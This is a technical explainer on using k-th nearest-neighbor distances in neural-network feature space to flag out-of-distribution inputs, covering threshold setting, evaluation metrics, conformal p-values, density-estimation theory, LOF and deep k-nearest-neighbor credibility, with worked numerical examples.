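# Nearest-neighbor distance scores for flagging unfamiliar inputs

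## What the score measures and how it becomes a decision to abstain

A nearest-neighbor distance score measures how far a new input lies from the examples a neural network learned from. A large score marks the input as unfamiliar, and the system using the network can then withhold the network's answer or pass the case to a person. The method doesn't change the network or require examples of unfamiliar inputs.

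Such a score is needed because an image classifier's fixed list of classes doesn't include "none of these." For every input, the classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that learned only to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. It has to output cat or dog, and it may do so with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separated the two animals in training.

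Researchers call inputs in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. In most tests, the OOD inputs belong to classes the network never learned, so no answer it gives can be right. Near-OOD inputs, such as a wolf shown to the cat-dog network, closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs, such as the airplane, are clearly different.

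### From an input to a distance

A network turns an image into class scores through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. This list, called an embedding or feature vector, gives the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Detectors usually use the penultimate features, the embedding from the last layer before the class scores, because training has separated the classes in that layer. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs landing some distance from every training point.

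Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Pass every training example through the finished network once and store its penultimate features. The stored collection is the memory bank.
2. Compute the same features for the new input.
3. Measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the new embedding to each stored one, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
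4. Take the k-th distance in that order, where k is a whole number fixed beforehand.
5. Flag the input as OOD if this distance exceeds a threshold.

If $z^*$ is the new embedding and $z_{(k)}$ its k-th nearest stored neighbor, the score is

$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

and the detector flags the input when $r_k(z^*) > \tau$, with $\tau$ the threshold. Sun and colleagues first divide every embedding by its own length, a step called L2 normalization. The labels of the neighbors play no part in the score. An input that falls among stored cats and one that falls among stored dogs count as equally familiar if the distances are equal.

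### Setting the threshold

A distance of 0.7 means nothing by itself, since the scale depends on the network and on k. The threshold therefore comes from the distances that familiar inputs produce, and is usually the value below which 95% of them fall. Setting it requires no OOD examples, which is convenient because nobody can collect a sample of everything a system might encounter. However, this procedure fixes only the rate of false alarms. The share of unfamiliar inputs that will fall below the threshold stays unknown until some appear.

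The familiar inputs used to set the threshold should be ones the memory bank does not contain, because a stored example is its own nearest neighbor, at distance zero. If stored examples were used with k = 1, every calibration distance would be zero, the threshold would be zero too, and the detector would flag practically every new input. Skipping the point itself in the search fixes this, but the threshold may still be a little low, because the network has fitted its training examples and their embeddings may sit closer together than those of fresh inputs. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, set their threshold from the reference set's own neighbor distances, aiming to flag 1% of familiar radar images. On a fresh set, the detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.7%, depending on the network and on k. Part of that excess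 may come from the slightly different viewing angle of the fresh images.

A small example with invented numbers shows the rule at work. Suppose 20 held-out familiar images have these distances to their k-th neighbors:

0.31, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38, 0.39, 0.41, 0.42, 0.44, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.64, 0.70, 0.83

Nineteen of 20 is 95%, so the threshold is the nineteenth value, 0.70. A new image at distance 0.66 is below the threshold and gets its class label. Another at 0.92 exceeds it, so the system abstains.

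Twenty distances are too few for real use. Twenty sorted values leave 21 gaps, counting the two open ends, and a new familiar input's distance is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of those gaps lie above the nineteenth value, so the expected share of familiar inputs refused is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%. With 10,000 held-out distances, the expected share is 5.01%.

### FPR95 and AUROC

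FPR95, one of the two most common metrics for reporting results, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and "positive" here means familiar. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) points out that other studies set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and then report the share of familiar inputs refused. The two quantities can differ widely for the same detector, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

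AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a larger distance than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counted as half. A random score gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* that neighbor distance on ImageNet-200, a photograph collection with 200 classes, has an AUROC of 93.5% against far-OOD images and 81.8% against near-OOD images.

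AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a working detector needs one, so it can perform much worse in use than its AUROC suggests. When Sun and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with pictures of scenes and places, neighbor distance had an AUROC of 89.9% and an FPR95 of 47.8%. It ranked about nine in ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar pictures correctly, but still let through almost half of the unfamiliar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting in an environment, found that the two measures disagreed less overall, with the same detector scoring best on both for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. But when the environment changed its behavior during operation, a detector could rank anomalies well and still be slow to cross its threshold.

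### What the numbers mean for refusals

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe abstention using two functions, a classifier and a selector. The selector compares a score with a threshold and either lets the classifier's answer through or blocks it. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 40%, it flags 60 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and misses 40. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which is 495. The system therefore abstains on 555 inputs, of which only 60, about 11%, are unfamiliar. Coverage is 94.5%, and the unfamiliar share falls from 1% of all inputs to 0.4% of answered ones. An FPR95 of 40% is realistic for near-OOD inputs. Sun and colleagues measured 38.8% when they tested a CIFAR-10 network on images from CIFAR-100, a related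 dataset with different classes, even though the network had been trained to pull embeddings of the same class together.

A better detector would not raise the 11% much. One with an FPR95 of zero would catch all 100 OOD inputs but still refuse the same 495 familiar ones, so 17% of its refusals would be correct. The share is low mainly because OOD inputs are rare. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, the original detector would catch 600 of them and refuse 450 familiar ones, and 57% of its refusals would be correct. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC depends on how common OOD inputs are, so an operator cannot predict this share from either metric alone. Raising the threshold until the detector refuses only 1% of familiar inputs would cut false alarms from 495 to 99, but it would also catch fewer OOD inputs, and FPR95 does not show how many fewer.

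Whether 555 refusals are tolerable depends on how much trouble each one causes. *STOOD-X methodology* (Luengo and Herrera, 2025) describes a system that responds to a flagged input by showing the user the nearest validated examples and the features they share with the new input. The user then decides whether to process it anyway. Because there are about eight false alarms for every real one, the speed of that check matters a good deal.

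### Unfamiliarity and error

A network can classify an input correctly even when the input's distance score is large. Rainey and colleagues tested this with 50 networks they trained to recognize ten kinds of target in simulated radar images overlaid with heavy random noise. They applied neighbor distance with k = 1 to other images of the same targets. For one network, labeled A, the detector flagged 891 of 1,345 simulated images without the noise as unfamiliar. The network correctly classified 98.2% of the flagged images and 98.9% of the rest.

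The result was the opposite on real radar measurements of the same targets. The detector passed 939 of 1,345 images as familiar and flagged the other 406. Network A classified only 76.3% of the passed images correctly, compared with 52.2% of the flagged ones, so distance did carry some information about errors in this case. But an operator who trusted the network on every passed image would still have been wrong almost one time in four. Across all 50 networks, the share of images that passed had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy in only one of four radar datasets, the one with the real measurements, and that correlation was weak.

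These radar images show familiar classes under changed conditions, which researchers call covariate shift. When an input belongs to a new class, which is a semantic shift, abstaining is always correct, however confident the network is. Distance scores can fail on new classes too. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' embeddings fell largely among the cats', since the network had never been trained to tell the two apart, and a distance based on Gaussian models of the features reached an AUROC of just 53.7%. Neighbor distance could hardly do better on embeddings that overlap so much. Their broader objection is that a feature-based detector measures whether an input's features lie far from those seen in training, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. That seems logically right, though how much it matters in practice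 depends on how often the two differ.

Heng and Soh modify the neighbor-distance score for operators who mainly want to avoid wrong answers. They split the memory bank into training examples the network classifies correctly and examples it gets wrong, then score an input by the difference between its log-distances to neighbors in each part. An input close to the training data can then still count as risky if the network tends to misclassify similar examples. They tested the scores with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet photographs and six altered or harder versions of them, measuring the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. Plain neighbor distance gave 9.8%, maximum softmax probability (the network's highest class probability) gave 8.4%, and the split version gave 5.9%. With a conventionally trained image model, the split version again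 had the lowest rate, 4.3%, while the other two were nearly level (5.6% and 5.4%).

Most evaluations still treat misclassifications and outliers separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for scoring a system on both together, because a deployed classifier encounters both.

### Turning a distance into a p-value

A flag is a yes or a no, and a raw distance has no natural scale. A p-value has one: it is the probability that a familiar input would look at least as unusual as this one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute it from held-out familiar data by counting. For distances the formula is

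$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{held-out distances} \ge r_k(z^*)\}}{n + 1}$$

with n the number of held-out distances. In the example above, none of the 20 held-out values reaches 0.92, so p = 1/21, or 0.048. An image at 0.75 has one value above it and gets 2/21, or 0.095. It would exceed the threshold of 0.70 and yet fail a test at the 5% level, because the added 1s correct for the small sample. An image at distance 1.9 would get the same 0.048 as the one at 0.92. Smaller p-values require more held-out data.

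The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, but a user has only one. With 20 held-out distances and a cutoff of p ≤ 0.05, there is a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that the set makes the detector refuse more than a tenth of all familiar inputs. Larger sets reduce this variation. Novello and colleagues formed 53 held-out sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the true refusal rates varied around the nominal 10% much as theory predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. They also corrected published AUROC values for this variation, which lowered them by one or two points per detector.

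Testing many inputs can produce many false flags. In the abstention example, 495 of the 555 flagged inputs were familiar. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, keeps this rate below a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most jq/m, and flags the inputs with the j smallest p-values. All the p-values are computed from the same held-out set, so if its distances happen to be small, every p-value will be too small, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate despite this dependence. But flagging 60 of 10,000 inputs at a false discovery rate of 10% requires the sixtieth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0006, which is impossible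 with fewer than 1,666 held-out distances.

Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference*, reuse the stored examples to test flagged inputs. They treat each data point as an unknown true signal plus Gaussian noise. When the neighbor distance flags an input, they test whether its true signal equals the average true signal of its k neighbors. An ordinary test would be biased because the same data already determined which neighbors were closest and that the input was far enough away to be flagged. Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the observed difference only with random outcomes that would produce the same neighbors and the same flag. Under that restriction, the test statistic follows a truncated Gaussian, and the p-value is its tail probability. The calculation extends to embeddings because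 common network layers are piecewise linear.

In simulations with 100 to 1,000 stored points, the uncorrected test raised more false alarms than its 5% level allows, while the corrected, selective test stayed within that level. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of possible neighbor sets, also stayed within it but detected almost nothing. The selective test's main weakness is that it assumes Gaussian noise, which Niihori and colleagues consider restrictive outside industrial settings. For their test on photographs of manufactured products, they chose ten of fifteen categories that seemed to follow a normal distribution. Their hypothesis is also narrower than the one Bates and colleagues test. A familiar input can differ from the average of its neighbors, and with little noise the test would find that difference significant. Niihori and colleagues argue that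 when only normal data are available, the same data must be used for both detection and testing. Bates and colleagues avoid this by setting some of the normal data aside, which requires no assumption about noise, so the selective test makes most sense when normal examples are too scarce to set aside.

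## Neighbor distance as a measure of density: the statistics from 1965 and later guarantees

The distance to the k-th stored neighbor also estimates how densely the training data fill the space around a point. The sparser the data, the larger a ball around the point must be to hold k of them. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965), in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function*, turned this relationship into a formula for density and proved that it converges to the true density.

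### The density formula

Probability density is probability per unit of volume. Suppose n points come from an unknown density f, and let r be the distance from a location z to the k-th nearest of them. The ball of radius r around z holds a share k/n of the sample. Its volume is $c\,r^d$, where d is the dimension of the space and c the volume of a ball of radius 1 (π in two dimensions, 4π/3 in three). If f is roughly constant inside the ball, the ball's probability is $f(z) \cdot c\,r^d$. Setting this equal to k/n gives

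$$\hat f(z) = \frac{k}{n \cdot c \cdot r^d}$$

With 1,000 points in a plane, k = 10 and r = 0.5, the density estimate is 10 / (1,000 × 3.14 × 0.25), or 0.0127. If the tenth neighbor is twice as far away, the estimate drops to a quarter of that.

For fixed k, n and d, a larger distance r gives a lower density estimate. Flagging every input with a distance above some threshold is therefore the same as flagging every input with an estimated density below some cutoff, so a detector can use the distance without computing the density or needing the values of c and d.

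Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry fixed the number of neighbors k and let the data determine the size of the neighborhood, whereas earlier estimators, such as Parzen's of 1962, set the size in advance from n. The true probability inside the resulting ball then follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, for any density f. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the mean, which is 14% for k = 50 and 100% for k = 1. For the estimate to converge as n grows, k must grow without limit, so that this random variation vanishes, and k/n must go to zero, so that the ball shrinks toward z. Setting k near the square root of n satisfies both conditions. If k is fixed, the estimate stays noisy however large n becomes.

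The proof covers only locations where f is positive and continuous. It therefore excludes places where training data never occur, which is where OOD inputs would ideally fall. A short argument covers some of these places. If z lies at least a distance h from everywhere the data can fall, then r is at least h, and the estimate is at most $k/(n\,c\,h^d)$, which goes to zero along with k/n.

The usual formula underestimates density at an edge. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry considered a density on a line that is zero below some value a and positive from a upward. An interval centered on a is half empty, so the formula would give about half the true density there. They corrected for this by measuring distance to the right only. Neighbor detectors make no such correction, so familiar inputs at the edge of a class look more unusual than they are. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry left for later work how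 well the estimate performs with a limited sample.

### Distance-based outliers and the local outlier factor

Database researchers arrived at similar scores around 2000, while looking for rare records such as fraudulent transactions. Knorr and Ng (1998) called a record an outlier if at least a chosen percentage of the data set lies farther from it than a chosen distance. This gives a yes-or-no label that depends on both choices. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim (2000) ranked records by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbor and reported those with the largest distances. OOD detectors use the same score, but they compute it on neural network features and with a separate memory bank.

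In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) objected that one distance scale cannot suit data whose clusters differ in density. Their example has a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the points in the loose cluster are farther from their nearest neighbors than the stray point is from the tight cluster, no setting of Knorr and Ng's two numbers flags the stray point without also flagging points in the loose cluster.

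Their remedy, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares a point's density with that of its neighbors. It takes three steps:

1. Define the reachability distance from point p to a neighbor o as the larger of two numbers: the actual distance between them, and the distance from o to its own k-th neighbor. This smooths out chance differences among points that are very close together.
2. Average the reachability distances from p to its k nearest neighbors. The local density of p is 1 divided by this average.
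3. Divide the local density of each neighbor by that of p, and average the k ratios.

A factor near 1 means that p is about as crowded as its surroundings. Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside a cluster have factors close to 1, and that these factors get closer to 1 as the spacing in the cluster becomes more uniform.

A small invented data set on a line shows how the two scores disagree. The tight cluster has 21 points spaced 1 apart, the loose cluster has 21 points spaced 10 apart, and a new point lies 5 units beyond the end of the tight cluster, far from the loose one. With k = 2, the scores are:

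| Point | Distance to second neighbor | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the tight cluster | 1 | 1.0 |
| Middle of the loose cluster | 10 | 1.0 |
| New point | 6 | 3.7 |

The new point's reachability distances are 5 and 6, which average 5.5, while the average for each of its neighbors is 1.5. Its LOF score is therefore 5.5/1.5, or about 3.7, far above the rest. But its neighbor distance is smaller than that of every member of the loose cluster, so a distance threshold low enough to flag it would also flag that entire cluster. The same problem can occur in a network whose cat embeddings are widely scattered and whose dog embeddings are tightly packed. A single distance threshold for both classes can then miss strange inputs near the dogs and flag ordinary cats.

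LOF shows no general advantage in tests, though. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, compared several detectors on raw data without neural networks. On 23 real data sets, LOF was the only method that lagged behind the others. It was clearly better than k-th-neighbor distance on three data sets with 617 to 4,970 dimensions, with an AUROC of 78.5% against 68.3% on one of them. On a fourth, with 500 dimensions, neither method did much better than chance. With 30 dimensions, LOF scored 81.0% and k-th-neighbor distance 97.6%. On a large collection of synthetic benchmarks, LOF failed a strict significance test in 60.2% of cases and k-th-neighbor distance in 58.3%. Averaging the distances to all k neighbors, a variant that Angiulli and Pizzuti proposed in 2002, failed slightly less often, in 56.5%.

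In network features, plain neighbor distance did much better than LOF in the one direct comparison. Sun and colleagues applied both scores, with k = 50, to a CIFAR-10 network trained to pull embeddings of the same class together. Averaged over five OOD datasets, FPR95 was 40.1% for LOF and 11.1% for neighbor distance. This kind of training may make the classes about equally compact, which would leave LOF little to correct. The result might differ for a network whose classes vary widely in compactness.

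### What dimension does to the distance

Solving the density formula for the distance r shows that r is proportional to the density to the power −1/d, so halving the density multiplies r by $2^{1/d}$. This is an increase of 41% in two dimensions, 7% in ten, and 0.14% in 511. Normalized vectors from a network with 512 penultimate features nominally have 511 dimensions, because they all have length 1 and lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it. A distance 10% larger would mean a density 2.6 times lower in ten dimensions and $10^{21}$ times lower in 511.

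The small response of r to density is not a problem by itself, because the random variation in r shrinks by the same factor. With k = 50, the 14% variation in the ball's probability becomes a variation in r of 1.4% in ten dimensions and 0.03% in 511. Halving the density changes r by about five times that amount in both cases. But this calculation assumes that the density is constant within the ball, and in high dimensions the ball is far too large for that assumption to hold.

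If 50,000 points are spread evenly over an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the nearest one to a random new point is roughly 0.01 away and the farthest nearly 2. On the 511-dimensional sphere of the same radius, the nearest is about 1.28 away, a typical one 1.41, and the farthest 1.54. The nearest neighbor's direction then differs from that of the new point by about 80 degrees, so it isn't near in any useful sense. This effect, called distance concentration, arises because a squared distance is a sum of contributions from all d coordinates. If these are roughly independent, the sum grows in proportion to d but its random variation only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so the differences between distances become small compared with the distances themselves. A density estimate based on the ball that reaches the nearest neighbor therefore describes the whole region within about 80 degrees of the new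 point and gives hardly any local information.

High dimension also produces hubs, which are stored points that count among the nearest neighbors of very many others. Suppose the features were 512 independent standard normal numbers. The squared distance of a stored point from the center would average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The squared distance between a new input x and a stored point z is

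$$\lVert x - z\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot z$$

If a stored point is two standard deviations closer to the center than average, its squared distance to every input is lower by 64. The last term, which depends on whether x and z point in similar directions, has a standard deviation of only about 45, so points near the center are nearest neighbors of many inputs. A small part of the memory bank therefore sets the detector's score for many inputs, including unfamiliar ones, and the score partly measures how far an input is from the center. Normalization removes the differences in length, but hubs can still form around the average direction if the embeddings tend to point one way.

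Both calculations assume that coordinates vary independently, but the coordinates of trained features don't. The centers of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. If the embeddings of each class also vary in only a few directions, the data occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface within the 511 dimensions, and the relevant exponent is the dimension of that surface. Neighbor distance depends on this low-dimensional structure, which gives familiar inputs close neighbors and means an unfamiliar input can stand out by lying off the surface.

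An input off the surface is much easier to detect than one in a low-density region on it. Suppose the k-th neighbor of a typical familiar input is 0.5 away along a flat ten-dimensional surface, and an unfamiliar input lies 0.5 above the familiar one at a right angle to the surface. By Pythagoras, the unfamiliar input's distance to that neighbor is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.71, which is 41% longer. The density would have to be 32 times lower to lengthen the distance that much for an input on the surface. More training data would shorten the familiar distances but never bring the unfamiliar one below 0.5. This advantage disappears for unfamiliar inputs whose features the network places on the surface, like the dogs that landed among the cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

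### Mistakes near the edge of the familiar region

Gu and colleagues analyze a data set that already contains some anomalies. A share ε of the points comes from an anomalous distribution and the rest from a normal one, and the two distributions cover regions that do not overlap. The score is the power mean, with exponent q, of the distances to the k nearest neighbors. It equals the plain average when q = 1 and approaches the k-th distance as q goes to infinity, so one proof covers both versions.

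If the normal data become denser from the edge of their region inward, every normal point far enough from the edge has a lower score than every anomaly, so the detector can mistake normal points for anomalies only near the edge. With enough data, this also holds with high probability for scores computed from a sample.

If the memory bank contains no anomalies and a gap of η separates the normal region from the anomalous one, an anomaly's distance to its k-th nearest stored point is at least η. A normal point has a smaller distance if more than k stored points lie within η of it. The probability within distance r of a normal point grows at least as $a\,r^b$, where b is the intrinsic dimension (the number of dimensions the data really occupy) and a is larger where the data are denser. With n stored points, a normal point therefore has a smaller distance than any anomaly if a exceeds $(k/n)/\eta^b$.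 Halving the gap multiplies the required density by 4 if b = 2, and by 1,024 if b = 10.

One condition is that k/n must exceed ε. Otherwise a clump of anomalies could supply all k neighbors for each of its members, and all of them would look normal. This can't happen with a clean memory bank, because unfamiliar inputs don't count as each other's neighbors, but it can happen when the training set contains corrupted or mislabeled images.

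The theorem is of little use for near-OOD inputs. It assumes a gap between the normal and anomalous regions, and near-OOD detection is hard mostly because the network's features may not produce one. Gu and colleagues illustrate the effect of a shrinking gap by moving a group of five anomalies toward a cloud of normal points. As the group gets closer, the score mislabels more of the cloud's outer points.

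### A radius that catches every zero-density point

Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define an OOD input as one where the training density f is exactly zero. They assume that f is smooth, in the sense that its values at two points differ by at most $C\,s^\beta$ if the points are a distance s apart, with β between 0 and 1. Their threshold is

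$$r = \left(\frac{k}{2\,C\,n\,v_d}\right)^{1/(\beta + d)}$$

where $v_d$ is the volume of the unit ball. With probability at least 1 − δ, every point of zero density has a k-th-neighbor distance above r, and every point with a distance above r has a density below a stated limit.

The proof starts from a point where f is zero. Smoothness keeps f below $C\,r^\beta$ throughout the ball of radius r around it, so the ball's probability is at most $C\,v_d\,r^{\beta+d}$. The threshold makes this bound equal to k/(2n), so the ball contains at most k/2 of the n stored points on average. If chance variation is small enough, the ball contains fewer than k points, and the k-th neighbor lies outside it.

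Keeping chance variation small enough, for all possible points at once, is what makes the condition on k so demanding:

$$k \ge 256 \cdot \left(\ln \tfrac{2}{\delta}\right)^2 \cdot d \cdot \ln n$$

For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and δ = 0.05, the right side of the condition is 256 × 13.6 × 10.8 × d, or about 37,700 · d. With two or more dimensions, k would have to exceed the number of stored examples. One step of the proof needs k to be four times as large as stated, which rules out even one dimension. For k to be 1% of the stored examples in a ten-dimensional space, the printed condition would require about 62 million examples. The experiments of Bahri and colleagues, whose results are in the next section, use k = 1, which violates the condition for every n and d. The theorem therefore doesn't support their results, and the results don't confirm the theorem.

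Catching every zero-density point means little by itself, since a detector that refuses every input does the same. The theorem is informative because it also limits the density of flagged points, which keeps the detector from refusing well-populated regions. This limit shrinks as $(k/n)^{\beta/(\beta+d)}$. With β = 1 and k held constant, a thousandfold increase in data would lower it by a factor of 1.9 in ten dimensions and 1.014 in 511. Bahri and colleagues derive a bound on false alarms from this limit, and that bound falls no faster. Because C is unknown, an operator could not set the threshold from the formula and would use the distances of held-out familiar inputs instead.

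A second theorem shows that if the densities at two points differ by more than a certain margin, the denser point has the smaller distance, so distance ranks the two correctly. The margin has one term that shrinks as k grows and another, $(k/n)^{1/d}$, that grows, so choosing k means balancing the two. With k = 50 and n = 50,000, the second term is 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.50 in ten and 0.99 in 511.

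Bahri and colleagues also explain why training with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, might help. They assume that it draws familiar embeddings toward a central point faster than it draws outside points toward the familiar region. Under this assumption, they prove that the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar distances rises. Experiments would have to show whether training moves embeddings this way.

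Low intrinsic dimension does not directly help the main theorem, because the theorem requires a density in the full d-dimensional space, and data confined to a lower-dimensional surface have none. One could restate the theorem for points on the surface, with the surface's dimension in place of d, but it would then no longer cover inputs off the surface.

### When a distance threshold is the best possible rule

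Low density under the training distribution is not quite what an operator wants to know. The better question is how probable it is that an input with these features is familiar, and the answer depends on where OOD inputs fall as well. Let ε now be the share of OOD inputs in use, and $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ the densities of ID and OOD features. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{ID} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{in}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{in}(z) + \varepsilon\,p_{out}(z)}$$

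The best detector accepts an input when this probability reaches some level β, here a chosen probability and not the smoothness exponent above. Sun and colleagues, having no information about $p_{out}$, assume that it equals a constant $c_0$ wherever $p_{in}$ is low and zero in the dense ID region. In the low-density part, the probability then depends on $p_{in}$ alone and rises with it. Requiring at least β amounts to requiring

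$$p_{in}(z) \ge \frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Replacing $p_{in}$ with the neighbor estimate, which has exponent m − 1 for m-dimensional normalized features, turns the condition into an upper limit on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor. The detector uses this limit as its rule.

The match is partly due to how Sun and colleagues set up the theorem. They place the border of the dense region at the density where the Bayes rule switches between accepting and rejecting inputs, and say that they chose it to make the theorem hold. This weakens the result only slightly, because OOD inputs spread evenly outside the border lead to a rule that accepts high density and rejects low density wherever the border lies, and moving the border changes only the cutoff.

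The assumption that OOD data are evenly spread matters far more. Suppose, with invented densities, that $p_{in}$ is 0.2 and $p_{out}$ is 0.01 at one location, while at another they are 0.5 and 2. If half of all inputs are OOD, an input at the first location has a 95% probability of being familiar, and one at the second has a 20% probability. Yet as a distance threshold is tightened, it rejects the first input before the second, because the training data are sparser at the first location. Near-OOD inputs that collect beside a familiar class create locations like the second, and no choice of threshold corrects the order. The assumption is also not neutral, because it refers to the network's feature space, and images spread evenly in some other sense would not be spread evenly there. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't simulate such universal OOD data and test on a varied but finite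 set of image collections instead.

The theorem also equates the distance rule with a Bayes rule computed from estimated densities, not from the true ones. For the step between the two, Sun and colleagues cite a convergence result by Zhao and Lai (2020), in which the expected error of the density estimate shrinks along with

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/(m-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}}$$

For the CIFAR-10 network, with m = 512, k = 50 and n = 50,000, the first term is 0.987. Reducing it to 0.5 would require k/n to be about $10^{-154}$, so the result gives no useful guarantee for a data set of realistic size unless the features vary in far fewer than 511 dimensions. All of these guarantees also assume that the stored embeddings and those of new familiar inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which is doubtful once the network has fitted the stored examples.

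## From neighbors' labels to neighbors' distances, 2018 to 2021

A density estimate uses only the distances to a point's neighbors, but every stored training example also has a class label. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses the labels instead of the distances. The method finds the stored examples most similar to a new input and checks whether they belong to the predicted class. By 2021, Bahri and colleagues were flagging unfamiliar inputs by distance alone and comparing the results with label counting.

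### Counting labels at every layer

Deep k-nearest neighbors takes a network that has already been trained and replaces its final decision with one based on stored examples:

1. Pass every training example through the network and store the output of each layer together with the example's label.
2. For a new input, find the k most similar stored examples at each layer. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A hashing technique speeds up the search.
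3. For each possible class j, count the neighbors, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity of class j.
4. Compute the same count for a calibration set of familiar examples held out from training, using their true classes.
5. The p-value of class j is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high as the new input's count for j.

With $\Omega_\lambda$ the labels of the k neighbors at layer λ, and m the number of calibration examples, the two formulas are

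$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \#\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}$$

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\#\{\text{calibration counts} \ge \alpha(x, j)\}}{m}$$

The method predicts the class with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-largest p-value is its confidence.

In a network with four layers and k = 75, a new handwritten digit has 300 neighbors. If 270 of them are nines and 30 are fours, the count of neighbors with a different label is 30 for nine, 270 for four, and 300 for every other digit. If 15 of 750 calibration examples have a count of 30 or more and none reaches 270, the p-value of nine is 15/750, or 0.02, and that of every other digit is zero. The method therefore predicts nine with 100% confidence and 2% credibility.

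Confidence is high because no other digit is plausible. Credibility is low, even though nine in ten of the input's neighbors have the predicted label, because familiar digits rarely have as many as 30 neighbors from the wrong class. A system that abstains whenever credibility is below 5% would reject this input. The formula omits the 1s that Bates and colleagues add to the numerator and denominator. Including them would change the result only slightly, to 16/751, or 0.021.

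Papernot and McDaniel search every layer because a network's mistakes must arise in one of them. If the network classifies an image of a nine as a four, some layer must have moved it from near the nines to near the fours. Its neighbors' labels then change from one layer to the next, and the count rises for both classes.

### What the tests of credibility showed

The test datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). Papernot and McDaniel chose k = 75 by a parameter search and set aside 750 calibration examples, or 850 for the traffic signs. Switching from the network's own decision to the neighbors' labels hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

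They then gave the MNIST and SVHN networks familiar test images rotated by 45 degrees, along with images from other datasets. One of these datasets was NotMNIST, which consists of the letters A to J in various computer fonts.

| Network trained on | Images shown | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST digits | 9% | 31% |
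| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated SVHN digits | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is lower in every row, but it is hard to tell from these averages how well a threshold would work. An average of 6% could mean that every letter has a credibility of 6%, or that 6% of the letters have 100% and the rest have zero. With a cutoff of 5%, the detector would accept all the letters in the first case and only 6% of them in the second. The two columns also have different scales, since the highest of ten softmax probabilities can't be below 10%, while credibility can be zero. Bahri and colleagues later compared AUROC on their own SVHN network, with k = 50 and CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. Label counting did better, at 87.3% against 82.1% for maximum softmax probability, but the gap was much smaller than the averages of 15% and 52% suggest.

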